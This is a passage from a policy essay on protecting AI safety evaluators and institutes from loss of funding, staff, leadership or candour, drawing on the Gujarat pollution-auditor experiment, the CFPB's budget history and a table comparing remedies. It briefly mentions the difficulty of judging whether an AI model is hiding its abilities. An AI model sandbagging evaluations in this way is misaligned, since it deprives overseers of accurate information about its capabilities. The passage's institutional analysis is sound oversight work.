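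The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required them to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the factories chose and paid the auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with more than 400 factories. Some kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.

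The ordinary auditors kept reporting pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories reduced their pollution. The people and instruments were much the same, so the difference came mainly from who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

A government could copy this by charging AI companies a fee and assigning evaluators from an approved list. But AI evaluations are harder to check than smoke readings, which anyone with the right instrument can repeat. Two good evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is hiding its abilities. There are also few qualified evaluators.

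### Protected budgets and pay

Multi-year budgets give a hostile minister fewer chances to cut a group's money. If each budget decision carries a 10 per cent chance of a ruinous cut, a group with annual budgets has about a 28 per cent chance of avoiding one over twelve years, while a group with four-year budgets has about a 73 per cent chance. This could overstate the benefit of longer budgets, since a minister who decides only once every four years may consider cuts more seriously. Paying specialists outside the normal civil service scale, as AISI does, also helps to keep them.

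Secure funding can't replace a willing leader, though. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which protects bank customers, has had one of the best-protected budgets in Washington since its creation in 2010. Its money comes from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. But the court had already ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss the bureau's director at will. In February 2025 Trump's acting director ordered the staff to stop most work and told the Federal Reserve that he would not take the next payment. Congress then cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half. Britain's Government Digital Service fared less badly, but it too lost its authority while it was well funded.

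### How the remedies compare

The ratings below are judgements based on the cases above, and each assumes that a government or company adopts only that remedy. "Candour" means the freedom to report an unwelcome result.

| Remedy | Loss of leader | Loss of patron | Loss of money | Loss of staff | Loss of candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term, two bosses and control of staff (Naval Reactors) | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong | Some |
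| Separately funded technical authority (NASA's first version) | Some | Weak | Some | Some | Strong |
| Legal duties on companies | Some | Strong | Weak | Weak | Some |
| Regulator with legal powers (EU AI Office) | Some | Some | Weak | Weak | Some |
| Company board or trust | Some | Some | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Outside evaluators whom companies choose | Some | Weak | Some | Some | Some |
| Outside evaluators whom a government assigns and pays | Some | Some | Some | Some | Strong |
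| Multi-year budget and exempt pay | Weak | Weak | Strong | Some | Weak |

Several of these remedies make up for one another's weaknesses. A legal duty discourages a company from stopping its tests, and an evaluator that the company did not choose can judge whether the tests are good. That evaluator needs people who could earn far more elsewhere, so it needs protected funding and an exemption from the usual pay rules.

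Keeping staff is the hardest part to arrange by law. Naval Reactors is rated strong on retention because it trains its own people from the start of their careers, a system that took Rickover decades to set up. A new AI institute would have to hire from the companies it tests, and would lose many of its staff back to them.
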